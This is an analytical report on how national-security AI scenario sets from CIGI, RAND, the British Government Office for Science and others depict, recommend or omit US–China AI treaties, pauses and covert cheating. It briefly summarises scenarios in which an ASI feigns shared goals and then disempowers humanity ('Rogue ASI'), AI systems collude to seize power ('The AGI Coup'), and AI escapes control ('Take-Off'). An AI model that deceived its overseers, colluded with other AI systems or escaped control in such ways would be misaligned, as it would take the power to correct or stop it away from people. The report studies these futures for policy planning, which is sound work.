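# How national-security scenario sets represent cooperative and mutually restrained AI futures

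## Scenario sets and the kinds of cooperation to look for in them

A scenario set is a group of contrasting accounts of the future that an organisation publishes together so that people can test their plans against each one. Governments and security institutes use these sets to prepare for events they cannot predict, and in 2025 and 2026 several of them published sets about very capable AI. These sets usually deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans in every or nearly every field. Most of the scenarios involve rivalry between the United States and China.

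Rivals also make agreements. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington. Officials who rehearse with a scenario set practise only for the futures it contains, so it matters whether any of those futures includes a US–China agreement on AI and, if so, what happens to that agreement.

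### Why planners write several futures

Most forecasting models project past trends forward. Their users can vary an assumption, such as the growth rate of GDP, to get high, medium and low results, but each model assumes that the whole system keeps working the same way. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a method guide from the British Government Office for Science, warns that such models become less reliable over longer periods because the system itself changes. Scenario writers instead describe several worlds that could each follow from the present. According to Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2024), the aim is policy that can succeed in several futures, "not just the one we assume".

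Security planners have a further reason to consider unlikely futures, which is that the harm could be large. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a set from the American research organisation RAND, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. They argue that even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a response, and quote the economist Thomas Schelling on "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". By this reasoning, planners could include a future in which rivals cooperate even if it is improbable. But the reasoning starts from dangers, so planners who follow it may never think to include a treaty that works.

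Scenarios are not predictions, and New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists the risk that people will mistake them for forecasts among the method's limitations. Whether a scenario set includes a US–China treaty is therefore no evidence of whether its authors expect one.

### How planners build a set

GO-Science teaches the most common method, the two-by-two. Participants list the forces that could change their policy area and keep those that are both important and uncertain. They turn each into an axis between two opposite outcomes, then choose two axes that are reasonably independent of each other. Crossing the two axes gives four combinations. Participants describe life in each, name it and write it up as a story.

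In an invented example, the defence ministry of an AI power is deciding whether to build an undeclared data centre. Its planners pick two uncertainties about 2035: how fast AI improves, and whether their country and its main rival inspect each other's data centres.

| | No mutual inspection | Mutual inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | *Marsh*: both sides own modest systems and spy to learn what the other has. | *Canal*: inspectors count chips, find little, and treasuries complain about the cost. |
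| Fast AI progress | *Rapids*: each side trains stronger systems every few months and assumes the other is ahead. | *Lock*: no large training run starts until inspectors from both sides have cleared it. |

The planners can now test the data centre against each scenario. In *Marsh* it costs a lot and achieves little. In *Rapids* it may be the ministry's best asset. In *Canal* and *Lock* it is a covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other party in breach of an agreement, and its discovery could end the inspections. If the planners had used the speed of progress and the number of companies at the frontier as their two axes, they could have written four good scenarios that included no inspections, and they would have missed this risk.

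Real sets are often larger. The best-documented example on the security side comes from Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published in 2026. It grew out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 with about 30 participants. The authors used three uncertainties:

- how far AI capabilities get by 2030, with five values from a stall to exponential growth;
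- whether users can reliably control the systems, with two values;
- how many developers stand at the frontier, with three values (many, two, or one).

Five times two times three gives 30 combinations, too many to rehearse in a day, so Cass-Beggs and da Mota kept five: a stall in AI progress; advanced AI short of AGI; several controllable ASIs; one controllable ASI; and one or more ASIs that nobody controls. They favoured extreme cases because, they argue, governments neglect them. They left out AGI because they expect it to be a brief stage, since the owners of the first AGI could run many fast copies of it and reach ASI almost at once. They kept controllable ASI, even though they consider human control of ASI highly unlikely on short timelines, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. For each scenario, they wrote assumptions, implications, policy responses and a short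 narrative.

The scenario set merges the "plateau" and "fast" trajectories because people living through a plateau could not be confident that it would last. The one exception is a plateau that governments impose and guarantee by policy. In that world, states have agreed to stop, but it did not become one of the five scenarios. Selecting scenarios can therefore remove a cooperative future, just as the choice of axes can.

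Other sets fork into alternative endings. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a civilian think tank, crosses the speed of progress with the concentration of AI development and tells five scenarios with two endings each. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), the paper version of the same set, describes morphological analysis as part of its method, in which the analyst lists many factors, gives each several possible values, and looks for combinations that are consistent. Cooperation may appear in one ending of a forked scenario and fail in the other, so the unit to look for is a branch, meaning a scenario or ending presented as a future in its own right.

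The time span also matters, because treaties are slow and a scenario that stops in 2030 leaves little room for one. GO-Science advises looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. The Ottawa workshop covered the minimum, from 2025 to 2030. In the only Centre for Future Generations ending with a full licensing treaty, the parties sign it in about 2031, after a year of debate.

### Four kinds of rival cooperation, and two lookalikes

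Rival cooperation is agreement or joint action between competing powers, chiefly the United States and China. It comes in at least four kinds.

- Verified arms control: rivals limit particular weapons or military uses of AI and have a means of checking that the others comply. In "Multipolar world", an ending by the Centre for Future Generations, both powers pause selected military AI programmes while outside auditors watch data centres and chip plants.
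- Joint development: rivals build or run a system together. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list, in one line, a variant in which several governments control a single ASI through an international organisation.
- Mutual pause: rivals stop or slow specified AI development at the same time. In a footnote Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a coordinated global ban on AGI and ASI that would hold capabilities below human level across the board.
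- Shared safety standards: developers in rival countries meet the same technical requirements. In "Licensed utopia", another ending by the Centre for Future Generations, a treaty between the United States, China, the EU and dozens of other countries obliges licensed companies to use standard alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

A single agreement can belong to more than one kind. The "Licensed utopia" treaty, for example, also caps model capability and requires inspections to verify the cap. Titles can also be misleading. The deal behind the "Unstable pause" ending restricts the public release of stronger models but lets both countries keep developing them internally, so at the outset it is not a mutual pause in the sense above.

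Two other arrangements can be miscounted as rival cooperation. The first is allied cooperation, joint action among friendly states. In the opening scenario by Pavel and colleagues, the United States and the EU agree on common AI rules and, with other allies, keep advanced chips away from China and Russia. This is not rival cooperation, because China is the target of the agreement and not a party to it.

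The other is restraint that comes only from the threat of sabotage, as in the proposal that each power should hold back for fear that its rivals would attack its AI projects. In such a world, nobody has promised anything. This kind of restraint is not always easy to separate from cooperation. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend considering protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", and if rivals negotiated such protocols, that would be a minimal form of cooperation. Fear can also produce a real agreement. The military pause in "Multipolar world" follows a nuclear standoff over Taiwan, but it counts as cooperation because the two governments exchange commitments and let auditors in.

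### Reading a set for cooperation

Five questions bring out how the authors of a set handle rival cooperation.

1. Is there a cooperative branch? A variant in a footnote or a one-line entry in a list does not qualify, since officials cannot rehearse a future that nobody has described.
2. Who cooperates? The parties may be governments, companies or scientists, and the rival power may or may not be among them.
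3. Does the agreement hold until the story ends, or does a party evade it, leave it or let it decay?
4. Do the authors call the cooperation optimistic, implausible or exploitable, or treat it that way?
5. Does cooperation happen in the story, or do the authors only recommend it as a response, a policy for governments to adopt when faced with the scenario?

The fourth question needs firm definitions because it is easy to read a judgement into a text that has none. *Calling* cooperation something means using the word for that judgement or a near synonym, while *treating* it that way means conveying the judgement through the plot or the choice of scenarios.

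Cooperation counts as "optimistic" when the text or title describes it as hopeful, best-case or utopian, or when it depends on luck that the text presents as unusual. A happy ending is not enough. "Licensed utopia" qualifies on its title alone. GO-Science's guide advises against such titles, telling writers not to give the scenario they prefer a positive name and the others negative ones. Some of this slant can come from the axes, because when each axis has an obviously good end, the scenario that combines the good ends is bound to look like wishful thinking. In a teaching example from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the axes are social cohesion and speed of technology adoption, and the corner with high cohesion and fast adoption is a "thriving, inclusive digital society".

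The label "implausible" applies when a scenario set describes cooperation as unlikely, unrealistic or politically out of reach, or gives that as the reason for leaving it out. Leaving cooperation out without comment does not count, and neither does describing it as difficult. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, for example, write that a policy-imposed plateau would be challenging to maintain, but add that it could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than a natural one. The phrase "unrealistic cooperation" in the CNAS report does count, but it refers only to the hope of resolving the US–China rivalry through cooperation, and the same report recommends a diplomatic channel with China on AI. The label therefore covers only the specific form of cooperation that a report dismisses.

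"Exploitable" applies when a paper shows or argues that one party could gain by cheating while the other complies, usually through a covert project. General mistrust between governments is not enough. In the "Diplomacy" scenario by the Centre for Future Generations, the American president's advisers consider a halt to AI development but fear that, even with a treaty with China, either country could have secret sites. The scenario qualifies because their fear is specifically about cheating.

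### Which sets count as defence-oriented

A set is defence-oriented if a defence or security body wrote it, if such a body or a government's security officials sponsored it, or if it was written mainly for people who make security policy. Sets often meet only some of these criteria, but one is enough. Pavel and colleagues work in a RAND centre whose mission is to advance the security of the United States and its allies, but gifts from RAND's supporters and income from its operations funded their study, not a defence ministry. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* qualifies because it is meant to help decision-makers prepare for the national-security effects of AGI. CIGI is a civilian institute, but its set qualifies because the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the workshop, and because security and intelligence officials took part.

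The defence-oriented CNAS report follows the US–China contest through four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it. It offers no contrasting futures, so it is not a scenario set, but it is good evidence of how defence analysts talk about cooperation.

Civilian sets serve as the comparison. If no set anywhere had a cooperative branch, the likeliest explanation would be the subject itself. If civilian authors write such branches and defence-oriented authors mostly do not, the explanation may be the security framing, the axes or the selection. The two groups have had some contact, which helps narrow this down. The Centre for Future Generations thanks Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Jeff Alstott of RAND for advice or comments on its scenarios, without claiming their endorsement, and Pavel and colleagues also thank Alstott for his support. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the civilian set in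 their own, so at least these two had seen a US–China treaty written out as a scenario before they published a set without one.

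## Sets that recommend cooperation but do not depict it

Cass-Beggs and da Mota write in their executive summary that managing the risks of AI will probably take significant international cooperation, "including between rival AI powers". They recommend such cooperation, but rival powers never reach an agreement on AI in the five futures they narrate.

There is a good argument for recommending cooperation in a scenario set without depicting it, but doing so leaves officials with a list of agreements to seek and no picture of life under one.

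### The five Ottawa scenarios

Each story takes place in 2030. In "AI Stall", AI is only slightly more capable than it was in 2026, and AGI looks technically impossible before 2050. Companies in most countries have caught up with the frontier, so anyone with a phone and an internet connection can afford good AI, including criminals and terrorists. AI has helped attackers more than defenders in cybersecurity and bioterrorism. The scenario set describes a complete stall as highly unrealistic, but includes it to separate the effects of wider adoption from the effects of better AI.

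In "Precarious Precipice", AI agents complete coding and engineering jobs that would take a human expert hours or days, and millions of humanoid robots are at work. These systems still lack a few capabilities needed for AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or accelerating. Countries that adopt AI quickly pull ahead in wealth and military power, so every country faces pressure to automate more than it thinks wise. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that a country may be unable to keep adoption at the level it prefers unless others accept similar limits. By the end, a growing number of people want policies that would keep the benefits of existing systems and prevent AGI. Governments act on this demand only in a footnote, which describes a global ban.

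"Hypercompetition" has two versions. In one, five companies each control an ASI. Two of the companies are in the United States, two are in China and one is elsewhere. Their governments either leave them alone or take orders from them. In the other version, the American and Chinese governments each control one ASI through the military. Neither can be confident of defeating the other without suffering badly itself. According to the story, this could produce a stable duopoly, especially if the ASIs advise their owners that both sides would gain from living in peace. This passage comes closer to mutual restraint than any other in the five stories. It still falls short of rival cooperation, because the two governments promise each other nothing, and the story immediately goes on to warn of miscalculation and catastrophic war.

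In "Hyperpower", a single company or government reaches ASI first and uses it to hold everyone else back. The danger is tyranny, possibly permanent, by whichever faction controls the system. In "Rogue ASI", nobody controls the ASI. Reckless companies overtook more cautious ones, which had built systems that were safe by design or kept them contained. The ASI pretends to share human goals while it needs human help, then destroys or disempowers humanity.

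The set's summary chart has a column headed "Possible Response". International cooperation is the only response listed there for each of the three scenarios that involve ASI.

| Scenario | Main security danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Misuse of AI | Promote adoption; strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Humans gradually lose their role in the economy and in decisions | Manage disruption; coordinate regulation |
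| Hypercompetition | War between ASI powers | International cooperation to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower | Global tyranny | International cooperation to ensure that ASI serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Existential risk to humanity | International cooperation to prevent uncontrollable ASI |

### How much cooperation the authors recommend

The full recommendations are more ambitious than the chart. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call for arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers to reduce the risk that competition over AI causes a war, and for limits on the use of AI in key military decisions. They also want governments to prevent anyone, anywhere, from developing AGI or ASI until "a legitimate and qualified decision-making process" finds that the risk to the world is tolerable.

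They sketch how that last proposal might work. Scientists would define capability levels above which a developer would need authorisation to build a system. Experts would estimate each proposed system's benefits and risks, but how much risk to accept would be a political decision, ideally with citizens involved. This would in effect be worldwide licensing of the most advanced AI, and the authors say it will only work if countries act together. They want other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the United States and China could join later if they are unwilling now.

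Nothing suggests that the authors left this future out of their stories because they thought it was impossible. They say they did not limit their proposals to what is politically feasible today, since a crisis can quickly change what is feasible. Their examples are the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They also had material they could have turned into a story set in 2030. Cass-Beggs had co-written a proposal for a framework convention on global AI challenges in 2024, and in 2025 both authors helped write a paper on how to design a joint international AI laboratory.

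A footnote to "Hyperpower" contains an argument for cooperation between rivals. Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that democratic checks and balances would prevent a takeover by a faction that controlled both the most powerful AI and the armed forces. They suggest placing the ASI under an organisation whose members include rival military superpowers, because each member could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. On this view, Americans might be safer from tyranny if their government shared control of an ASI with China than if it held the ASI alone.

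That claim is surprising, and a story would have been a good way to examine it. It could have shown where the data centres would be and what would happen to the organisation in a crisis over Taiwan. The paper says that such a body would need careful design so that no small international faction could capture it. But the paper never narrates joint control, and the appendix on the workshop records no discussion of it.

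### What the workshop participants said

The workshop ran under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to report what was said but not who said it. The appendix summarises seven discussions, two each on "Hypercompetition" and "Hyperpower" and one each on "AI Stall", "Precarious Precipice" and "Rogue ASI". Cooperation came up in all of them, but participants meant quite different things by it.

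Participants discussing "AI Stall" wanted allies to share information with one another, and those discussing "Precarious Precipice" called for verification across jurisdictions. In the version of "Hypercompetition" with two state-controlled ASIs, participants saw a new Cold War and proposed several tools used in the first, including diplomatic channels between the rivals and verification of compliance. They also generally agreed that export controls would be necessary, provided governments positioned them carefully enough not to worsen tensions. A government that followed all this advice would be negotiating with its rival while restricting the rival's supplies. This is normal for governments but hard to do well, and it would have made a useful exercise.

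The two "Hyperpower" discussions differed depending on who had the ASI. When it was China, some participants called the situation "the worst thing that could possibly happen". They proposed that countries with difficult relations with China jointly press it to stop using the ASI or accept safe terms of use. This would be an agreement of a sort, but one that a coalition extracted from a much stronger opponent.

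When the United States had the ASI, participants proposed a "new UN" and agreements made before anyone reached ASI. They then pointed out that the country with the ASI could cheat by negotiating an agreement, pretending to destroy its system, and continuing to develop it in secret. This meets the test for "exploitable", and the cheat would be the United States, Canada's closest ally. A Canadian intelligence officer who found evidence of such a project would face a very awkward decision, which officials cannot practise using any of the five narratives.

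Participants were most hopeful about cooperation when they discussed the "Rogue ASI" scenario. They considered emergency planning and research on controlling AI, but most emphasized avoiding the scenario through international agreements, because everyone has a reason to want humanity to survive. Several suggested that weaker AI agents could monitor a machine-readable agreement, so that compliance would not depend on goodwill between adversaries. Many wanted monitoring that would keep working during a conflict.

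In the closing session, one participant compared the situation to nuclear deterrence and ruled out the most ambitious kind of agreement, saying, "Mutual disarmament will not happen." The same person thought that rivals had to talk anyway, because mutual assured destruction without discussion "is just mutual destruction". Another observed that the riskiest scenarios were those in which the fewest people had ASI. It is not obvious how that applies to a single ASI controlled jointly by many governments.

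These are good ideas and objections for one day's work, but they came up in separate discussions of different futures, so nobody had to fit them together. For example, someone who believed in machine-readable agreements never had to explain how one would reveal that a government had pretended to destroy its ASI.

The recommendation to cooperate can also get lost when others describe the exercise. A policy paper from Canada's Network for Strategic Analysis (2026) says in one sentence that the exercise walked officials through the risks and concluded that governments must prepare now for human-level or superhuman systems within five years. That sentence summarizes the main finding fairly but leaves out the need for rivals to cooperate. Readers seem likely to remember the stories better than the recommendations, though one sentence is thin evidence for this.

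### Two other official sets

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a borderline case of a defence-oriented set. Ministries use it for every kind of policy, including health and employment, but the government's AI Security Institute helped produce it and the Ministry of Defence took part in the workshops.

The paper scores each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on global cooperation. "Take-Off", in which AI races ahead and escapes human control, gets a 1. So does "Transformation Economy", in which two American companies dominate the market and AI replaces large numbers of office workers. "Open Frontier" gets a 2 because the world has largely split into American and Chinese spheres of influence, and "Slow Burn" gets a 3. Only "Augmented Growth" gets a 5. Even at 5, countries share standards for governing AI but continue to compete and to militarise it.

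In "Augmented Growth", a series of dangerous incidents has pushed governments to act. Allies, including the EU and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), have agreed on safety standards for the most capable systems. Shared international rules keep humans involved in most military uses of AI. The economy booms and AI systems mostly behave as intended. But countries only partly comply with the wider international standards because they still fear losing their strategic advantage. Governments struggle to check who is complying and increasingly suspect that some countries are breaking the rules.

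"Augmented Growth" is a scenario branch that depicts cooperation, but it leaves unclear whether rivals take part. It names only allies as parties to the safety standards and does not say whether China has accepted the military rules. It therefore shows allied cooperation in detail and only hints at anything wider. It is still more useful than a recommendation would be, because the suspected cheating gives officials a problem to work on and the story treats cooperation as neither perfect nor pointless.

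Elsewhere in the document, the Government Office for Science gives global agreement on industry safety standards as an example of a "shock", an event "we don't expect to happen". That counts as calling this form of cooperation implausible, but the office still advises planners to test their policies against such surprises as well as against the scenarios. A planner would add universal standards to one of the scenarios, see which other futures became more or less likely, and work out what contingency plans would help.

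After the British set was published, the Department of Health and Social Care extended "Augmented Growth" and two other scenarios further into the future and used them to look for weaknesses in its own plans. The department kept the global cooperation in the story but reinterpreted it to mean whether the UK builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. That reading makes sense for a health ministry, but a defence ministry would have to restore the rivals it leaves out.

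"Augmented Growth" is a recent addition. The Government Office for Science developed its first set in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, and geopolitics was already one of the uncertainties. In one scenario from that set, "AI 'Wild West'", authoritarian states are among the many owners of moderately capable AI, according to the summary in the office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The 2026 update describes the themes of "Augmented Growth" as entirely new and says the scenario was added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. This suggests that nothing in the first set was quite like it.

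*Global Trends 2040*, which the US National Intelligence Council published in 2021, is older and covers far more than AI. This section includes it because a security body wrote it and because it handles cooperation in almost the opposite way to the Ottawa paper. Two of its five scenarios contain some cooperation between rivals. In "Competitive Coexistence", according to the Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, the United States and China have restored a robust trading relationship while still competing for technological dominance. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", the EU and China lead a global coalition after an environmental disaster.

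In *Scenarios for 2040*, the National Intelligence Council, an American intelligence body, imagines China helping to lead a global rescue effort after a disaster so severe that the US–China rivalry becomes "less central". China's partner in leading the coalition is the EU, not the United States. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents also push governments to cooperate. Neither story includes an agreement on AI, and in both, governments cooperate after something has gone badly wrong. That may be realistic, but it would be a poor route to an agreement on preventing ASI, because the first disaster could leave nobody to make one.

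A former chair of the council, who has spent his career around intelligence assessments, writes for the consultancy SMA that "Competitive Coexistence" is the closest of the five scenarios to what he would bet on. That scenario includes both rivalry and cooperation.

The council's legal position may help explain why its scenarios include cooperation. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to recommend policies, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Global Trends 2040*, a magazine article about the report. The Ottawa set had a column of responses where cooperation could go. The council's had none, so if its analysts thought cooperation mattered, they had to depict it in a scenario. One set is not enough to show that the rule caused the difference, especially a set about the whole world and not just AI. But the council's set does show that security analysts can depict rivals cooperating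 without endorsing cooperation.

### Is an agreement a policy or a future?

The argument for the Ottawa approach is that scenarios should contain only conditions that planners cannot control. Testing a policy against conditions that already include it is circular. To prevent this, the Government Office for Science has a rule that its scenarios leave out any UK government intervention, so that departments can test their own. A foreign ministry deciding whether to seek an arms-control treaty, for example, will not get much help from a story in which the treaty already exists and works well. It needs to see the world without a treaty and then ask what a treaty would change. The Ottawa chart follows this order.

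Defence planners also have good reason to focus on danger. Without rehearsal, a government may handle a successful treaty clumsily, but it could lose everything in a war between ASI powers. Cass-Beggs and da Mota hope for a treaty that works, so they have less reason to include one among their five scenarios than to include a neglected danger.

Leaving cooperation out of the scenarios may strengthen the case for it. War, tyranny and extinction are very different outcomes, yet all three lead to a recommendation for international cooperation. Planners use this method to find policies that help in several contrasting futures. An official who has read about all three outcomes also has more reason to contact Beijing than one who can hope for a sixth scenario in which someone else has already done so.

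This argument is strong for a government's own choices but much weaker for an agreement between the United States and China, especially in a Canadian document. Canada can propose a treaty but cannot make either country sign, so for Canadian planners their decisions are outside conditions, just like the speed of AI progress. The British rule excludes only British policy, so the British scenarios could include standards agreed by the EU and the Five Eyes, and could equally have included a US–China treaty. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list the geopolitical context among the key AI powers as an uncertainty, one of many variables they mostly left out of the scenarios for simplicity.

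American planners are in a different position because they can decide what to offer but not how China responds. They could write one future in which China accepts and another in which it refuses, then test the same offer against both. This would not be circular, because the futures would differ in China's behaviour and not in the policy being tested.

The chart also makes it easy to miss when cooperation would have to happen. In "Hypercompetition", two governments have ASI and could respond by negotiating. In "Rogue ASI", cooperation would have to come earlier because, according to the paper, it is most likely too late to stop a rogue ASI once it can outthink humanity. The paper lists global cooperation as something to prepare beforehand. In "Hyperpower", whoever controls the only ASI is, in the paper's words, effectively omnipotent over everyone else, and has little reason to bargain. This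 is presumably why the participants in that discussion wanted agreements before ASI existed.

In two of the three ASI scenarios, the recommended response works only if the scenario never happens. A successful agreement would lead to a different 2030, in which ASI was technically possible but governments were holding it back. The report's most ambitious recommendation aims for that world, but none of the scenarios depicts it.

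Security officials would still face enough threats in that world to give a planner who cared only about danger plenty to write about. Some body would have to decide which risks were tolerable, and the United States and China would presumably both want a veto. Canada might discover that an American company had passed the capability threshold without permission. Governments would still be following the advice to encourage the adoption of reliable AI, which would give companies more money and more reason to approach the limit. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list as an uncertainty whether better algorithms will let developers train advanced AI on less powerful hardware, which would make a covert project cheaper and harder to find.

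It is also hard to judge from a list how much countries would give up under an agreement. The authors divide their proposals into "no regrets" policies, which should help in most or all of the scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter most in one. The first group includes building a shared understanding of AI risks with rival powers, and the second includes an international agreement with the power to enforce a moratorium on ASI. Planners would normally carry out the first group and only prepare the second, but the authors think governments may need to implement both as soon as possible. They consider the cost of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the stakes. That may well be true of diplomacy and monitoring, but a moratorium that lasted for years would mean giving up some of the growth and medical advances that the authors expect from AI, a loss that voters would notice.

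Other kinds of exercise can fill only part of this gap. RAND's crisis games simulate a meeting of senior US national-security officials. They can show whether players would seek an agreement, but not how well it would be working five years later.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe their report as a starting point and invite readers to vary the scenarios. The simplest variation would begin at the end of "Precarious Precipice", where the public is already calling for a halt before AGI, and continue with the global ban mentioned in the footnote. It would need a new scene in which a Canadian official learns that the ban may be failing and has to decide whom to tell.

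## RAND's eight AGI futures and the treaty both sides evade

In "The Corked Bottle", one of eight AGI scenarios that Pavel and colleagues published at RAND in July 2025, the United States and China sign a treaty limiting AGI, and then both cheat on it. In the other seven, the two powers reach no agreement on AI.

The treaty in this scenario does a fair amount of good even while both governments are breaking it, and the nuclear agreements RAND compares it with have a better record than the comparison suggests. The scenario therefore gives little reason to reject treaties.

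### How the authors built the set

Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a method that RAND researchers described in the early 1990s. Planners using it list the assumptions behind a plan, ask which could fail, and choose signposts, which are developments that would show an assumption starting to fail. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and would transform the world. They describe each scenario briefly, then discuss what else would have to be true for it to happen.

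RAND's researchers drafted the first scenarios after reading academic work on AI and geopolitics, along with statements from companies, journalists and technologists. They then interviewed 26 people for about an hour each. Most were AI experts, but the group also included writers on geopolitics and former policymakers. The researchers rewrote the scenarios using these interviews and further reading, and kept the futures with the largest effects.

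RAND's paper acknowledges that its scenario set is not exhaustive, that any of its assumptions may turn out to be false, and that the interviewees' blind spots may have carried over into the scenarios. It also warns that relying on a group made up mainly of AI experts may have led to an emphasis on technology and neglect of other factors. This is a weakness when the subject is a treaty, because whether a treaty holds depends on diplomacy and inspection at least as much as on AI, and there may have been few specialists in those subjects among the 26.

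RAND arranged the scenarios in a grid according to how centralised AGI development is and who gains power. It chose centralisation because interviewees kept raising it and because governments can influence it, for example through export controls on chips. Interviewees disliked a simple choice between the United States winning and losing, so RAND used four outcomes for who gains power.

| | AGI strengthens the United States | AGI strengthens its adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI is halted |
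|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers race closely | *Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads*: the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. | *Cold War 2*: China draws level with the United States, and both build AGI as fast as they can. | *The Wild Frontier*: AGI becomes cheap and spreads to companies, criminals and other groups that states cannot control. | *The Corked Bottle*: the powers sign a treaty after an accident, then evade it. |
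| One developer leads | *The New '90s*: Washington takes control of AGI development and gains a lead of years. | *Authoritarian Advantage*: AGI suits centralised rule, and China's influence grows as America's shrinks. | *The AGI Coup*: AGI systems work together and take power from humans. | *Mushroom Cloud Computing*: China fears falling behind for good and turns to force. |

The table has no column for a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, because RAND expects such gains to favour one side. A treaty that both powers kept would belong in the same cell as "The Corked Bottle".

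### A treaty that both powers break

The scenario starts when an AI system malfunctions on a large scale, perhaps damaging critical infrastructure. Governments begin to fear further accidents and the effect of AGI on international stability, so they agree on a treaty under which each country restricts its AGI development and accepts international monitoring of its data centres. The countries at the forefront, including the United States and China, sign it.

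Both sides then evade the treaty and keep funding powerful AGI, because the possible advantage is too large to give up. Monitoring is patchy, so each side suspects the other of doing the same. Governments have to rely on indirect signs of a violation, such as a scientific breakthrough, a marked change in economic growth or new infrastructure.

The United States and China are still afraid of the technology. Both explore military uses for AGI, but they struggle to test whether the systems are safe and reliable. The description ends with each power considering whether to break the treaty openly and pursue military dominance, use systems that fall just short of AGI in peacetime military operations, or take "some other option" that the description leaves unspecified. Better inspections would be an obvious candidate, since poor ones sustain the suspicion.

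Pavel and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both cheat than if neither does. They add that the standoff is stable for now but always close to "mutual destruction". That danger presumably arises because one government might decide the other is about to succeed. The basic game does not include this possibility, so two players who are both cheating have no reason to change course. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also applies game theory to the AGI race and finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create the conditions for cooperation. In "The Corked Bottle", fear of such risks is enough to produce a treaty but not to make the signatories keep it.

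The scenario does not really fit its column. RAND defines a halt as an outcome in which AGI development stops before anyone achieves AGI, so AGI has no effect on geopolitics. In this story, development continues, and suspicion about it dominates relations between the great powers. "Halted" describes what the governments promised to do. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), the newsletter item that announced the set, also describes the world as halting AGI development by multiple actors after a large malfunction. It omits the cheating, so anyone who read only the newsletter would think that RAND had described a treaty that works.

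### What the treaty achieves anyway

Both powers cheat, but they comply enough to slow AGI development significantly. In this scenario, the restrictions are also fairly effective at keeping AGI away from unaccountable groups.

The treaty's value is easier to judge against the other scenarios with several developers. In "The Wild Frontier", chips and models spread beyond any government's control, and reckless developers train superhuman systems. Some of these systems malfunction, which could damage critical infrastructure. Pavel and colleagues write that an early enough warning lets the treaty's signatories avoid this world. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China develop AGI as quickly as possible and have little room to coordinate on safety. "The Corked Bottle" has the same rivalry, but development is slower and fewer groups have the technology.

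On that comparison, an American official could reasonably support the treaty while expecting China to cheat. RAND does not make this argument, and it leaves out the risk that one power will cheat more successfully and pull ahead unseen. Some analysts would also dispute that slower development is a benefit. Sarah Kreps argues that faster AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania commissioned with RAND.

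The benefits depend on AGI remaining expensive or difficult to develop. If a small group could train it on cheap hardware, an agreement among governments would do little to keep it from criminals. Falling development costs would therefore be a warning sign for anyone planning around this scenario.

The same assumption makes the cheating harder to explain. If AGI needs huge data centres, they should be difficult to hide, yet the monitoring in the story is patchy. The paper says that verification would mean monitoring "complex and opaque technological developments", but does not explain how either power escapes detection. A government might build a data centre inside a closed military site, in which case inspectors would need access to more places. It might also run forbidden work in a data centre that inspectors already visit, and they would then need to know more about what the computers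 were doing. An exercise based on "The Corked Bottle" would have to choose one of these methods, because officials cannot rehearse a response to cheating in general.

### The halt that comes through war

The "Mushroom Cloud Computing" scenario has no treaty. The United States has a growing lead in AI and is denying China advanced chips. China's leaders fear economic strangulation, a weaker hold on power at home and permanent inferiority. They decide they must take radical action, and might threaten military force to gain control of Taiwan, which makes many of the world's most advanced chips.

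RAND labels the scenario "War" in its grid, but the description stops before a war begins. Despite the scenario's title, nobody uses a nuclear weapon. RAND also doesn't explain directly how the conflict would halt AGI. The main clue is an assumption that a state could block a rival's AI programme by controlling key points in its supply chain. RAND acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong, in which case AGI would probably spread to many developers.

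Their main precedent is Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, when Japanese leaders facing American sanctions chose war over decline. They also cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities, as evidence that states will take military risks to stop a rival from acquiring a powerful technology. They point out that China, unlike Japan in 1941, has nuclear weapons and is deeply integrated into the world economy, which might restrain it.

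The column for halted development therefore contains a treaty that fails to stop AGI and a war that might stop it, but no case in which governments agree to stop and then do so.

### Which future the authors present as hopeful

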